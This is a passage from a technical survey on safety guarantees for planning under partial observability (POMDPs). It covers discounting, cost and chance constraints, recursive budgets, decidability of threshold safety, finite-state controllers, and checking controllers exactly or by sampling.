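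The problem arises because the agent must stay on the ledge for ever. Raising the slip probability even slightly above zero drops the chance of doing so from 1 to 0, but changes a discounted sum only slightly. Alur and colleagues draw two further conclusions. If a designer's estimates of the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the best policy for the estimated model can have no chance of staying safe in the true one. And no learning algorithm can guarantee a limit on the number of poor policies it tries that depends only on the size of the problem and the desired accuracy. Neither conclusion applies to avoidance over a fixed number of steps, where a small error in the model has a small effect.

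An exact translation exists if the software maximises the long-run average reward. The robot earns 1 at each step until its first fall and 0 from then on, so the average tends to 1 on safe runs and 0 on the others. Its expected value is therefore the probability of safety. This reward is as sensitive to small modelling errors as the safety probability. Chakraborty and colleagues also note that existing online planners mostly handle discounted sums.

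### How close to one the discount must be

Chakraborty and colleagues accept an approximation. For any one policy, the discounted score approaches the true probability of safety as λ approaches 1. From this they derive a proposition in two parts, for any threshold α and any tolerance ε above zero:

1. There is a λ such that if a policy scores above α, it is safe with probability above α − ε.
2. If a policy is safe with probability above α, there is a λ at which it scores above α − ε.

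The second part could be stronger, because discounting never lowers the score and such a policy therefore scores above α at every λ. The first part is worded as if one λ works for all policies, but in the proof λ is chosen after the policy is fixed. No single λ works for all policies. A robot that can wait safely for n steps and then drives into a hole scores 1 − λⁿ, which exceeds α for any fixed λ if n is large enough, even though the robot is certain to fall. A single λ does work for all finite-state controllers with at most k nodes, because there are only finitely many of them.

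Even then, the proposition gives no threshold for how close λ must be to 1. That depends on the transition probabilities and on how late the falls come. For a fall at step 1,000 to count as at least 0.9 of a fall, λ must be about 0.9999, and the planner then has to look thousands of steps ahead. Chakraborty and colleagues keep λ at 0.95 throughout. They acknowledge in a footnote that they do not work out ε for each example and that tasks with longer horizons may be more sensitive to the choice. Before accepting a candidate controller, they use a model checker to compute its undiscounted safety probability, so a badly chosen discount can cause the search to miss a good controller but cannot cause them to accept an unsafe one.

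### Limits on cost and limits on failure

A constrained POMDP takes the price of a fall out of the reward altogether. Each action has a reward R and a separate cost C, and the planner solves

maximise E[Σ λᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ λᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ĉ,

where ĉ is the budget. A designer can set several budgets at once, for example one for energy and one for wheel damage. A chance-constrained POMDP has the same objective but replaces the budget with a limit Δ on the probability of failure. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) defines failure by a set of state-action pairs and calls the probability of failing from a given belief onwards the "execution risk". It argues that users find such limits intuitive, since industries such as aviation already set their requirements as target failure probabilities.

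The execution risk can be computed recursively. If f is the probability that the next action fails at once, then

risk(b) = f + (1 − f) · E[risk(b′)],

where b′ is the belief after the next observation, given that the action did not fail.

A limit on the probability of falling can make a randomized policy the single best choice, which no penalty does. If the two-cell robot may fall with probability at most 0.1, its best policy is to always step after silence and to step with probability 0.51 after a beep, which reaches the goal with probability 0.684. With a penalty, this policy is optimal only when P = 0.44R exactly, and every other probability of stepping after a beep is then equally good. Ho and colleagues note that optimal policies for constrained POMDPs may need to be randomized in this way, although randomizing brings no benefit when avoidance is the only aim.

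Whether a cost budget amounts to a limit on failure depends on what the designer charges for.

| Cost charged | Expected total cost | Relation to Pr(F bad) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the first fall, no discount | Pr(F bad) | Equal |
| 1 for the first fall, discounted | E[λᵀ] | Equal or lower |
| 1 for every fall, if the robot can fall repeatedly | Σ Pr(at least n falls), over n ≥ 1 | Equal or higher |
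| At least m units of damage in every failed run | E[damage] | At least m · Pr(F bad) |

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) objects that constrained MDPs bound only an expected value and cannot guarantee a limit on the probability of failure. This objection is too strong for the first row, where the expected cost equals the failure probability, and for the third, where the budget is a valid but cautious limit on that probability. In the fourth row, the budget caps the failure probability at ĉ/m. The discounted row is the main concern, because a policy can stay within the budget while its failure probability is well above it. Ho and colleagues use a definition that discounts costs in this way.

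Limiting average consumption is a poor way to keep an agent from running out of a resource. *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs* (2016) calls a limit on expected consumption a "soft constraint" because it guarantees nothing about any single run. A rover that uses 2 units of charge on half its trips and 14 on the other half uses 8 on average, but with a 10-unit battery it would be stranded half the time. It is safer to include the charge in the state and treat an empty battery as a bad state, as in the Refuel grid.

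Chance constraints also vary in how they treat time. Some planners divide the permitted risk evenly over the steps, which is valid because the probability of failing at some step is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities. A total of 0.05 over 50 steps then allows 0.001 per step, so the robot cannot pass through a doorway with a risk of 0.02, even if the rest of the route is risk-free. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) limits only the total, so the robot can take more risk at the steps where it is most useful. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, add an adjustable confidence level to the constraint and find that the strictest setting comes very close to an ordinary chance constraint.

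### Budgets that follow the robot

A budget fixed at the start lets Ho and colleagues' rover drive into a tunnel that is probably rocky, and it also makes planning harder. Normally a planner can find the best continuation from each belief separately and combine the results. Here, whether tunnel A fits within the budget after a bad reading depends on how much of the budget the rover would have used after a good one.

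Replanning at each step does not solve this. In a simplified version of the tunnel problem, a standard planner for constrained POMDPs earns an average reward of 12.00. When Ho and colleagues had it replan after each observation, the average dropped to 6.12. The first plan assumes reward from rocky tunnels that the later plans avoid. A planner that accounted for this change would have taken the other option at the start and earned 10.

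A recursively constrained POMDP makes the budget part of the robot's situation. The remaining budget d starts at ĉ and changes with each action:

d′ = (d − C(b, a)) / λ,

where C(b, a) is the expected cost of the action under the current belief. The division by λ restates the remainder in the next step's units. The requirement to stay within the budget after every history then means that the expected future cost never exceeds d. Ho and colleagues prove that a planner can treat the pair (b, d) as the state and solve the problem from each such pair onwards, and that some deterministic policy is optimal whenever any policy meets the constraints.

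They compared their algorithm, ARCS, with the standard planner on several problems. A violation is a trial in which the remaining budget becomes negative.

| Problem | Standard planner: reward (violations) | With replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tunnels | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Full tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, medium | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
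| Rock sampling, large | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
| Tiger behind a door | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |

The violation rates measure the recursive requirement, which the standard planner is not designed to meet. Its average cost stays close to or below the budget in every row, as its own specification requires. The rates do show that reckless behaviour is common across these problems. Preventing it reduces the reward by almost nothing on the medium rock problem and by well over a third on the large one. Some of that loss may come from the search rather than the stricter requirement. On the medium rock problem with a budget too large to constrain the policy, ARCS reached a reward of 15.3 after 1,000 seconds, while the standard planner reached 24.0. Any policy that ARCS returns on finishing is proven to meet the constraints, but ARCS may never finish on some problems.

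Some planners that search a tree of possible futures enforce a cost budget through a penalty. They subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight until the expected cost fits the budget. Using one weight for the whole tree can lead to short-sighted choices. In *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) let the weight depend on the history, and report safer outcomes on a toy example and two large problems.

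Cost budgets can also be harder to meet when an agent has limited memory. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed window of recent actions and observations. Shortening this window changes which policies satisfy the constraint and how much reward each one earns. An agent that forgets an early warning may have no policy that stays within the budget, even when an agent with full memory has one.

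### Separate thresholds for arriving and for crashing

Wang's *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability and Quantitative Objectives* replaces the budget with a direct requirement on beliefs. A belief is safe if it assigns the unsafe states a total probability below δ₂, and it is a goal belief if it assigns the goal states a total probability above 1 − δ₁. Whatever the agent observes, the policy must reach a goal belief within a fixed number of steps, passing only through safe beliefs.

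Wang illustrates the difference with a robot that picks up a cup with either hand. The goal threshold is 0.8 and the safety threshold is 0.2. The left hand succeeds with probability 0.9 and hits the shelf with probability 0.1. The right hand succeeds with probability 0.85, hits the shelf with probability 0.1 and otherwise does nothing. With a reward R and a penalty P, the expected value is 0.9R − 0.1P for the left hand and 0.85R − 0.1P for the right, so the left hand is better whatever the values of R and P. Both hands satisfy a cost budget or a chance constraint of 0.2, so the left hand is still better under either of those. But after using the left hand, the robot sees no cup with probability 0.25, and in that case its belief that it has hit the shelf rises to 0.28. This exceeds the safety threshold, so Wang's objective rules out the left hand and selects the right.

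The example supports the objective less than it seems to. Both hands hit the shelf equally often. The right hand passes because its sensor reading is uninformative. The robot sees a cup with probability 0.8 whatever has happened, so its belief doesn't change. The left hand would also pass, with a better chance of success, if the robot ignored the reading after using it. The objective penalises the robot for receiving that reading even though it comes too late to prevent anything, as with a fall that the robot can feel.

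Ho and colleagues' constraint can accept or reject the left hand, depending on how the designer sets the costs. If the cost applies to the movement of the hand, the left hand costs 0.1 and is acceptable. If it applies to being in the unsafe state afterwards, the reading raises the expected cost to 0.28 and the left hand is unacceptable. A requirement on every belief is most useful when the robot still has decisions to make, such as whether to keep crossing a room when it has probably already hit something. Wang has such tasks in mind, including autonomous driving and disaster rescue.

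Wang also uses rewards to choose among the policies that meet the thresholds. In one task, an office robot must fetch a can without hitting obstacles and should pass through as few taped-off areas as possible.

### The case for budgets

*Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) notes that agents usually have several things to gain and several to avoid. Combining these into one reward makes the problem easier to solve, but the designer must then guess how to weight them against each other. With budgets, the designer sets each limit in its own units and the solver works out the weights. Budgets also suit harms that build up gradually, such as wheel wear or the length of a conversation with a user. No single state is bad in these cases, so there is no state for a formula like G ¬bad to exclude.

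Budgets also work on problems too large for exact methods. The same work extends tree search with budgets to continuous spaces, where a planner cannot list the states, let alone the belief supports. But Ho and colleagues point out that online planners of this kind cannot guarantee at any given moment that the constraint holds. These planners choose each action as they go and produce no finished controller for a model checker to examine.

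## What has been proved about deciding safety

An online planner can choose good actions one at a time without determining whether any policy meets the specification. A designer who knew that none did could change the robot or the map instead of continuing to search. The question of whether such a policy exists takes as input a finite POMDP with exact probabilities, a set of bad states and, where needed, a goal, a threshold α or a number of steps H. Whether a program can always answer it depends on small differences in how the question is worded.

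| Is there a policy that ... | Can a program always tell? |
|---|---|
| avoids bad states for H steps with probability above α | Yes (PSPACE-complete) |
| avoids bad states for ever with probability one | Yes, in exponential time |
| reaches the goal and avoids bad states with probability one | Yes (EXPTIME-complete) |
| avoids bad states for ever with probability above zero | Yes |
| avoids bad states for ever with probability above α, for α between 0 and 1 | No |
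| reaches the goal with probability as close to one as desired | No |

EXPTIME is the class of problems that a program can solve in time exponential in the size of the input, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. Every program that solves an EXPTIME-complete problem takes exponential time on some inputs, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-complete problem.

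"No" in the table means that the problem is undecidable: no program stops with the right answer on every input. A program may still answer correctly on many inputs if it is allowed to run forever on others.

The fixed-horizon problem is decidable because there are only finitely many ways to act for H steps. A robot with four moves that cannot tell safe cells apart has 4ᴴ possible plans, which is about a million for 10 steps and 10³⁰ for 50. A program can explore possible futures one at a time, so it needs little memory even when it takes a long time. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete. For the fixed-horizon problem, this result assumes that H is at most polynomial in the size of the model.

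### Which objective the 1999 theorem covers

The usual reference for the undecidability of threshold safety is *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999). Its main theorem, which concerns success rather than safety, is that no program can always tell whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. The paper then extends the result to POMDPs with several objectives, including "state-avoidance models".

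The theorem about plans concerns the highest probability of reaching something. It does not directly cover avoidance, because the best probability of avoiding a hole is one minus the lowest probability of reaching it. *Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (Chatterjee, 2009) proves the avoidance case directly. In its models, every action has at least an even chance of ending the run in an absorbing state. The run therefore ends with probability one, and avoiding the bad absorbing states is the same as reaching the safe ones.

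The proof turns Post's correspondence problem, a word puzzle that no program can solve in every case, into a question about safety. The puzzle has several types of tile, each with one string on top and another below, and each type can be used any number of times. The aim is to lay tiles in a row so that the combined top and bottom strings match. For example, laying the tile 1/12 and then the tile 21/1 gives 121 on both lines.

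Lightly adjusted, Chatterjee's construction works as follows. The robot has one action per tile, plus an action "stop", and it receives no observations until the run ends. For each line of the puzzle there is a small machine with four states: two working states, a safe sink and a bad sink. Laying a tile sends the robot to the bad sink with probability ½. Otherwise the tile divides the remaining probability between the working states so that, after a row w of |w| tiles,

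Pr(second working state) = θ(w) / 2^|w|,

where θ(w) is the line's string read backwards as a decimal fraction, so that 12 becomes 0.21. Reading backwards matters because adding a tile then shifts the existing digits to the right, which a fixed set of transition probabilities can do. "Stop" leads from the second working state to the safe sink and from the first to the bad sink. The probability of surviving therefore spells out the string.

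The full model combines copies of the two machines, by random choice at the start and by running some in parallel. Let d be the difference between the survival probabilities of the top and bottom machines. A robot that lays at least one tile and then stops survives with probability

1/8 − d²/8 + bonus,

where the bonus shrinks with each tile and is always smaller than d²/8 when the strings differ. If the strings match, d is zero and the robot survives with probability above 1/8. If they don't match, the probability is below 1/8, and a robot that never stops gets exactly 1/8. Some policy beats 1/8 if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a program that decided threshold safety would also solve every puzzle.

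The difficulty remains even when the model is small or the threshold is changed. The construction needs fewer than a hundred states however hard the puzzle is, because only the number of actions and the probabilities change. Chatterjee also moves the threshold from 1/8 to any other fraction strictly between 0 and 1 by adding a chance, at the start, that the run is certain to be safe or certain to fail.

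### Why almost-sure questions need only supports

Almost-sure questions are decidable because only the belief support matters, and a model with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports.

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability one from a belief b. Its probability of success is an average over the states the robot might be in:

Pr(success from b) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr(success from s).

An average of numbers that are at most one can equal one only if every number with a positive weight is one. The policy therefore succeeds with probability one from each state in the support, so any other belief with the same support is also winning under that policy. Junges and colleagues use this lemma to replace infinitely many beliefs with finitely many supports. The lemma fails for thresholds below one. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability 1 from cell A and 0.7 from cell B. From the belief (0.9, 0.1), its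 average is 0.97, which meets a threshold of 0.9, but from (0.5, 0.5), its average is 0.85, which does not.

For avoidance, a counting argument bounds how far ahead a program has to look. The set of supports from which the robot can guarantee survival for k + 1 steps lies inside the set for k steps, and once two successive sets are equal, all later ones are too. If there are N supports, the sets stop shrinking after at most N steps, so a robot that can guarantee N safe steps can guarantee safety forever.

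Chatterjee uses similar reasoning to show that if a robot can stay safe with probability as close to one as desired, it can stay safe with probability one. Suppose no policy is perfectly safe from a known starting state. Then every policy has some failing run of at most N steps, and that run has probability at least pᴺ, where p is the smallest nonzero probability in the model. The best possible probability of staying safe is therefore at most 1 − pᴺ, which is always below one. This bound is too weak to guide practice, since N is about 1.1 billion for the small Obstacle grid.

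An agent trying to reach a goal can sometimes make its chance of success as close to one as it likes, but never equal to one. In the tiger puzzle, for example, listening for longer raises the agent's chance of opening the correct door towards one. Chatterjee proves that no program can always recognise such cases.

Supports alone are also not enough to check a reach-avoid specification. Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms that look alike. The door of the first room opens with probability ½ at each attempt, and the door of the second never opens. After any number of failed attempts, both rooms are still in the support. If one treats the supports as the states of an ordinary MDP, every attempt has some chance of success, so the robot gets out almost surely. But a robot in the second room never gets out. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar counterexample with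 a single action. Junges and colleagues prove that a winning belief has a winning support in this MDP, and then treat the two problems as equivalent, but the two-room example shows that the converse fails. A correct check tracks each possible state together with the support and requires a route to the goal from every possible state. For n states there are at most n · 2ⁿ such pairs, so the check still runs in exponential time.

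Junges and colleagues note that an almost-sure reach-avoid policy may need memory exponential in the number of states, because it has to track the current support, the set of states the agent could be in.

### Any threshold that can be beaten, a finite controller can beat

Chakraborty and colleagues state a theorem that if some policy stays safe forever with probability above α, then so does some finite-state controller. This matters because a policy that meets threshold safety might in principle depend on an ever longer history, which no robot could store. Their proof has four steps.

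1. Let W be the set of beliefs from which some policy guarantees safety. One finite-memory policy is safe from every belief in W, since it only has to track the support.
2. Runs that stay safe for ever enter W with probability one.
3. A policy σ that is safe with probability above α therefore reaches W with probability above α. The probability of reaching W within d steps rises towards this value as d grows, so it already exceeds α at some finite d.
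4. The controller follows σ for d steps, remembering the whole history. If the belief enters W, it switches to the finite-memory safe policy. If that hasn't happened after d steps, it may do anything.

The second step is false as stated. Suppose a robot starts in one of two identical rooms with equal probability. Room A is harmless, and in room B the floor gives way with probability 0.1 at each step. The robot stays safe forever with probability ½. But after n safe steps, its belief that it is in room B is 0.9ⁿ/(1 + 0.9ⁿ), which is about 0.005 after 50 steps and never reaches zero, so no run that stays safe enters W. A policy can therefore meet threshold safety without enough of its runs reaching a belief from which safety is certain.

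The error lies in the assumption that every belief outside W carries at least some fixed risk over the next few steps. The risk also depends on how likely the robot is to be in the dangerous state, and that probability can shrink towards zero. (The proof also looks only as many steps ahead as there are states, when a policy with memory may need as many as there are supports.)

The theorem still holds if the controller switches when the belief is close enough to W, instead of waiting for the belief to enter W. By Lévy's zero–one law, on almost every run that stays safe, the probability that σ remains safe from then on, given the history so far, tends to one. So for any small ε there is a depth d such that, with probability above α, the robot's history at depth d is one after which σ fails with probability at most ε.

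We take one such history and discard the states to which the belief gives very little probability. If ε is small enough, σ's chance of failing from each remaining state is below pᴺ. Any failing run of N steps would have probability at least pᴺ, so no such run exists. The remaining states therefore form a winning support, and the controller can switch to a finite-memory policy that is safe for all of them. The controller can then fail only if the robot was in a discarded state, and a smaller ε makes that as unlikely as desired. In the example, the controller assumes after enough safe steps that the robot is in room A.

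The theorem does not limit how much memory the controller needs, and no computable limit can exist. If one did, a program could compute the maximum number of nodes for any model and threshold, check every controller up to that size, and decide the problem, which Chatterjee's proof rules out.

### Finding a yes and confirming a no

If any policy beats the threshold, some finite controller does too, so a program can find one by checking all controllers with one node, then two, then three, and calculating the exact safety probability of each. On the four-by-three map with a threshold of 0.7, the search stops no later than four nodes, because the four-node controller described earlier is safe with probability 0.729. If no policy beats the threshold, the search never ends, and at no point does the lack of a result so far prove that no such policy exists.

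Checking a fixed number of steps can often prove that no policy meets the safety threshold α. The best probability of surviving H steps is computable, and it is never lower than the best probability of surviving for ever. If it is at or below α for some H, no policy survives for ever with probability above α.

As H grows, this bound falls to the true optimum. Let v be its limit. For every H, some policy survives H steps with probability at least v. There are finitely many first actions, so one of them begins such policies for infinitely many values of H. We can fix that action, then fix the next action after each possible observation in the same way, and so on. The resulting policy survives every horizon with probability at least v, so it stays safe forever with probability at least v.

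A program can run both procedures in parallel. If the optimum is above α, the search over controllers stops, and if it is below α, the horizon bound does. Both may run for ever only when the optimum equals α exactly. In the two-room example, the best probability of surviving H steps is ½ + ½ · 0.9ᴴ, so the horizon bound rules out a threshold of 0.51 at 38 steps. With a threshold of exactly 0.5, neither procedure stops, because the bound stays above 0.5 at every horizon and the search never finds anything better than 0.5, although a person can see the answer at once. Unsolvable tile puzzles produce the same kind of tie at 1/8.

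No general procedure confirms every "no" answer, but a program can approximate the best safety probability of any finite model as closely as desired. Madani and colleagues write that their results also apply to approximation problems, and the 2003 journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, limits this claim to objectives without discounting. The claim would still be too broad if it included the best safety probability, because the upper and lower bounds converge to that value.

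*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), in its summary of known results, lists approximating the best probability of reaching a goal as undecidable. Evaluating a particular controller gives a lower bound on this probability, and so does computing the best probability over a finite horizon. A longer horizon can only raise the computed probability, because a robot that hasn't reached the goal yet may still reach it later. But no general method gives upper bounds that converge to the true value. Reach-avoid problems are at least as hard, since reaching a goal is the special case with no bad states.

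### Robots that sometimes learn exactly where they are

Several recent results recover decidability by limiting how long a robot can stay uncertain about the state. Belly and colleagues define two classes of POMDPs with such limits. A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, the belief support almost surely shrinks to a single state infinitely often. It is strongly revealing if every possible transition can also occur with an observation that identifies the new state for certain.

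In their version of the tiger puzzle, listening gives the right side with probability 0.80, the wrong side with probability 0.15, and an unmistakable signal with probability 0.05. An agent that waits for the unmistakable signal opens the right door with probability 1. If every signal could be wrong, no policy could do this, however rare the errors.

Plain avoidance and reach-avoid with probability one are decidable without these conditions. Belly and colleagues add a method for endless tasks, such as visiting a charger again and again while entering mud only finitely often. They write such tasks as parity objectives, which give each state a number and require the highest number that recurs forever to be even. For strongly revealing POMDPs, deciding whether a policy meets a parity objective with probability one is EXPTIME-complete, and analysing the supports alone gives the right answer. The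 same holds for weakly revealing POMDPs when the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, but the problem becomes undecidable when they are 1, 2 and 3. A weakly revealing POMDP can also take a very long time to reveal its state. In one family of examples with n + 2 states, this cannot happen before step 2ⁿ − 1, which is more than a million steps for 22 states.

For thresholds, Asadi and colleagues prove that if a POMDP is strongly revealing, a program can approximate the best probability of meeting any parity objective in exponential time. Programs could already approximate this probability for avoidance, so the result adds a limit on the running time. For reaching a goal, the result makes approximation possible, which it isn't for POMDPs in general.

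Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, show that a program can approximate this value under a different condition. The current state, the action and the observation together must determine the next state. The robot may never learn where it started, but its moves add no uncertainty, so the number of states it could be in never grows. The class includes problems in which a robot always sees its position but doesn't know which of several maps it is on. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) studies a restricted class of models without observations, in which a program can approximate the best long-run average reward but the exact problem remains undecidable.

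Few of the standard grids satisfy the revealing conditions. Asadi and colleagues note that a strongly revealing POMDP is just an MDP if each state produces exactly one observation. So a map where the robot sees only the colour of its cell is strongly revealing only if every cell has a different colour. In all six grids assembled by Junges and colleagues, each state produces one observation and there are far fewer observations than states, so none is strongly revealing. In Evade, the robot can scan the whole grid, but this alone does not make the model weakly revealing, because the condition must hold for every policy, including those that never scan.

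Small changes to the sensors can bring a grid into one of these classes. A position fix that arrives with probability 0.01 after every move, wherever the robot is, makes a grid strongly revealing if position is the only hidden part of the state. If a pursuer or a battery level is also hidden, the fix must reveal that too. If each move either succeeds or leaves the robot in place, a grid meets Fijalkow and colleagues' condition whenever a successful move always looks different from a failed one. A chessboard colouring ensures this, but the four-by-three map does not, because neighbouring cells along the robot's row share a colour.

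A designer can check for strong revelation in polynomial time by inspecting each transition, but checking for weak revelation is EXPTIME-complete. Belly and colleagues propose adding a small chance of revelation to every transition of any POMDP, so the theory can be useful even for a grid that fails both tests. A policy can ignore the extra information, so if no policy succeeds almost surely in the modified model, none does in the original. Likewise, if the best safety probability in the modified model is below α, the original cannot reach α either.

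### One small grid

Undecidability applies to an infinite collection of inputs and means that no single method works for all of them. For any one grid and threshold, the answer is still yes or no, and someone may find it by a calculation or argument specific to that grid.

The exponential bounds are worst cases too. The small Rocks grid has few enough supports to list on a laptop, and Junges and colleagues report that their search method handles models with billions of supports. The larger Obstacle grid has far too many to list, though it has fewer states than Rocks.

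With a threshold, the undecidable cases are exact ties, which a designer can usually avoid by accepting a slightly lower threshold, such as 0.899 instead of 0.9. Near ties are a bigger problem in practice. Both procedures eventually stop, but they may first have to examine enormous controllers or very long horizons, and the time already spent doesn't show how much longer they will need.

The proofs also do not show that threshold safety is undecidable for gridworlds as a family. The tile construction needs an action for every tile and transition probabilities tuned to the strings, whereas a typical grid robot has four moves, each leading to a neighbouring cell and succeeding with the same fixed probability.

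## Checking one given controller by calculation and by sampling

Threshold safety is undecidable because it requires searching for a policy. Once a designer has picked a finite-state controller, there are no choices left to search over, only random outcomes, so a program can compute the controller's exact probability of failure in polynomial time.

### The product Markov chain

What happens next depends on two things, the robot's true state s and the controller's memory node n. The pairs (s, n) form a Markov chain, which is a model with random transitions and no actions. Chakraborty and colleagues define the transitions of this product chain, for sensors without noise, as

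P((s, n), (s′, n′)) = T(s, γ(n, O(s)), s′) if n′ = δ(n, O(s)), and 0 otherwise,

where O(s) is the observation in state s. If the sensors are noisy, one averages over the possible readings. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014) also averages over the controller's own choices, so that the construction covers controllers that pick actions and memory nodes at random.

Let x(s, n) be the probability of ever entering a bad state from the pair (s, n). These probabilities satisfy linear equations:

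- x(s, n) = 1 if s is bad
- x(s, n) = 0 if no possible path leads from (s, n) to a bad state
- x(s, n) = Σ P((s, n), (s′, n′)) · x(s′, n′) for every other pair, summed over all (s′, n′).

The controller's risk is then Σₛ b₀(s) · x(s, n₀).

The second line must set x to zero wherever failure is impossible, because otherwise the equations can have more than one solution. For example, if a robot stands still forever, the equation in the third line becomes x = x, which every number satisfies. The true probabilities are the smallest solution between 0 and 1, by a standard theorem used in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), and the zeros rule out all other solutions. *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) gives a similar system for a controller's discounted reward, where the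 discount alone makes the solution unique.

Each pair has one equation, so a ten-node controller on the small Refuel grid gives 2,700 equations. The equations use the true state, so the calculation works even if the robot can't see the bad states. A designer can also check separate bounds on falling and on arriving by solving two systems for the same controller.

Searching for a controller remains hard even when its size is fixed. On the four-by-three map, with three colours and four moves, there are 16¹² ways to fill in a four-node controller, or about 280 trillion. If the controller may also randomize, its probabilities become unknowns too, and the equations contain products of unknowns. Deciding whether such a controller, with a fixed amount of memory, can reach a goal with at least a given probability is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has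 a real solution. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) proves that the search is NP-hard even for a robot with no sensors or memory, which can only choose the probability of each action.

Software can still get the easy calculation wrong. Many programs start with every value at zero and substitute repeatedly into the equations until the values barely change. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* that this stopping rule can give arbitrarily wrong results. Suppose a robot falls with probability 0.0000001 at every step, forever. Its true risk of eventually falling is 1, but the first substitution raises the value to only 0.0000001. A program that stops when changes drop below 0.000001 would therefore report a risk of almost zero. Solving the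 equations directly avoids this error.

### A corridor with no sensors

A robot without sensors starts in cell 0 of a corridor. It should stop in cell 2, and cell 3 is a hole. The action "right" moves it one cell to the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place. The robot can also choose to stay where it is.

A controller that presses "right" three times and then stays needs four nodes, one for each number of presses so far. Its product chain has 16 cell-node pairs, and the robot can reach 10 of them. The table gives the probability that the robot is in each cell after each press.

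| Presses so far | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (hole) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.243 | 0.729 |

A controller that stops after two presses has a risk of 0 and ends in cell 2 with probability 0.81. One that presses three times has a risk of 0.729 and ends in cell 2 with probability 0.243.

The linear equations give the same risk by working backwards. Write x(c, k) for the risk in cell c after k presses. After the third press the robot stays put, so x(3, 3) = 1 and the other three values for k = 3 are 0. Then

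x(2, 2) = 0.9 · x(3, 3) + 0.1 · x(2, 3) = 0.9

x(1, 1) = 0.9 · x(2, 2) + 0.1 · x(1, 2) = 0.81

x(0, 0) = 0.9 · x(1, 1) + 0.1 · x(0, 1) = 0.729.

Both x(1, 2) and x(0, 1) are zero because too few presses remain to reach the hole. After two successful presses, the robot is where it should be, but its risk is 0.9 because the controller is about to press again.

The controller needs memory because it receives the same empty observation at every step. With one node and no randomness, it must either press "right" forever, which ends in the hole with probability one, or stay in cell 0. Tossing a coin to decide when to stop works much less well than counting presses. A two-node controller that tosses a fair coin after each press, and stops for good on heads, falls with probability 0.21 and ends in cell 2 with probability 0.24. No controller without sensors ends in cell 2 with probability above 0.81,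 however much memory it has. With a sensor that recognises cell 2, one node is enough. The robot presses "right" until it sees cell 2 and then stays, so it arrives with probability one and never falls.

### Failing paths as counterexamples

If a controller exceeds the allowed risk, a counterexample shows the designer how it fails. A counterexample is a finite set of paths through the product chain whose total probability exceeds the allowed risk. Each path ends at its first bad state, so the sum doesn't count any run twice.

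For the three-press controller and an allowed risk of 0.5, the path on which every press succeeds is a counterexample by itself. A controller that presses four times fails on four paths. On one of them, the first three presses succeed, and this path has probability 0.729. On the other three, exactly one of the first three presses fails and the fourth takes the robot into the hole. Each of these paths has probability 0.0729. If the allowed risk is 0.8, the most likely path and any one of the others form a counterexample, with a total probability of 0.802. If the allowed risk is 0.9, a counterexample must include all four paths.

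A program can collect such paths in order of probability. Probabilities multiply along a path, so if each transition has length −log P, the most likely failing path is the shortest, and standard algorithms can list the paths from shortest to longest. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) credits Han and Katoen with the idea of using sets of paths, but objects that the sets can be too large to explain anything. For example, if a robot falls with probability 0.001 at each step, it takes 693 paths to exceed an allowed risk of 0.5, and they differ only in how long the robot survives. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) deals with this by removing loops from the chain before searching, so that one path in the simplified chain stands for a group of similar ones, which in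 this example would be all 693.

If a controller fails threshold safety, a finite counterexample exists unless the failure probability equals the allowed risk, in which case no set of failing paths can have a total probability above that risk. Chakraborty and colleagues state the result without this exception.

Counterexamples of this kind don't work for a controller that fails to reach its goal, because a finite path can't prove that the robot will never arrive. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore add a step limit to goals, so that a finite path can show that the robot missed the limit. For avoidance requirements, any controller that meets the bound must act differently somewhere on at least one path in the counterexample, and some search tools use this to correct a candidate controller.

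### How much a clean test record proves

Sampling replaces the equations with trials. One runs the controller n times in a simulator and counts the failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than this, fewer than one test series in twenty would come out clean.

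| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
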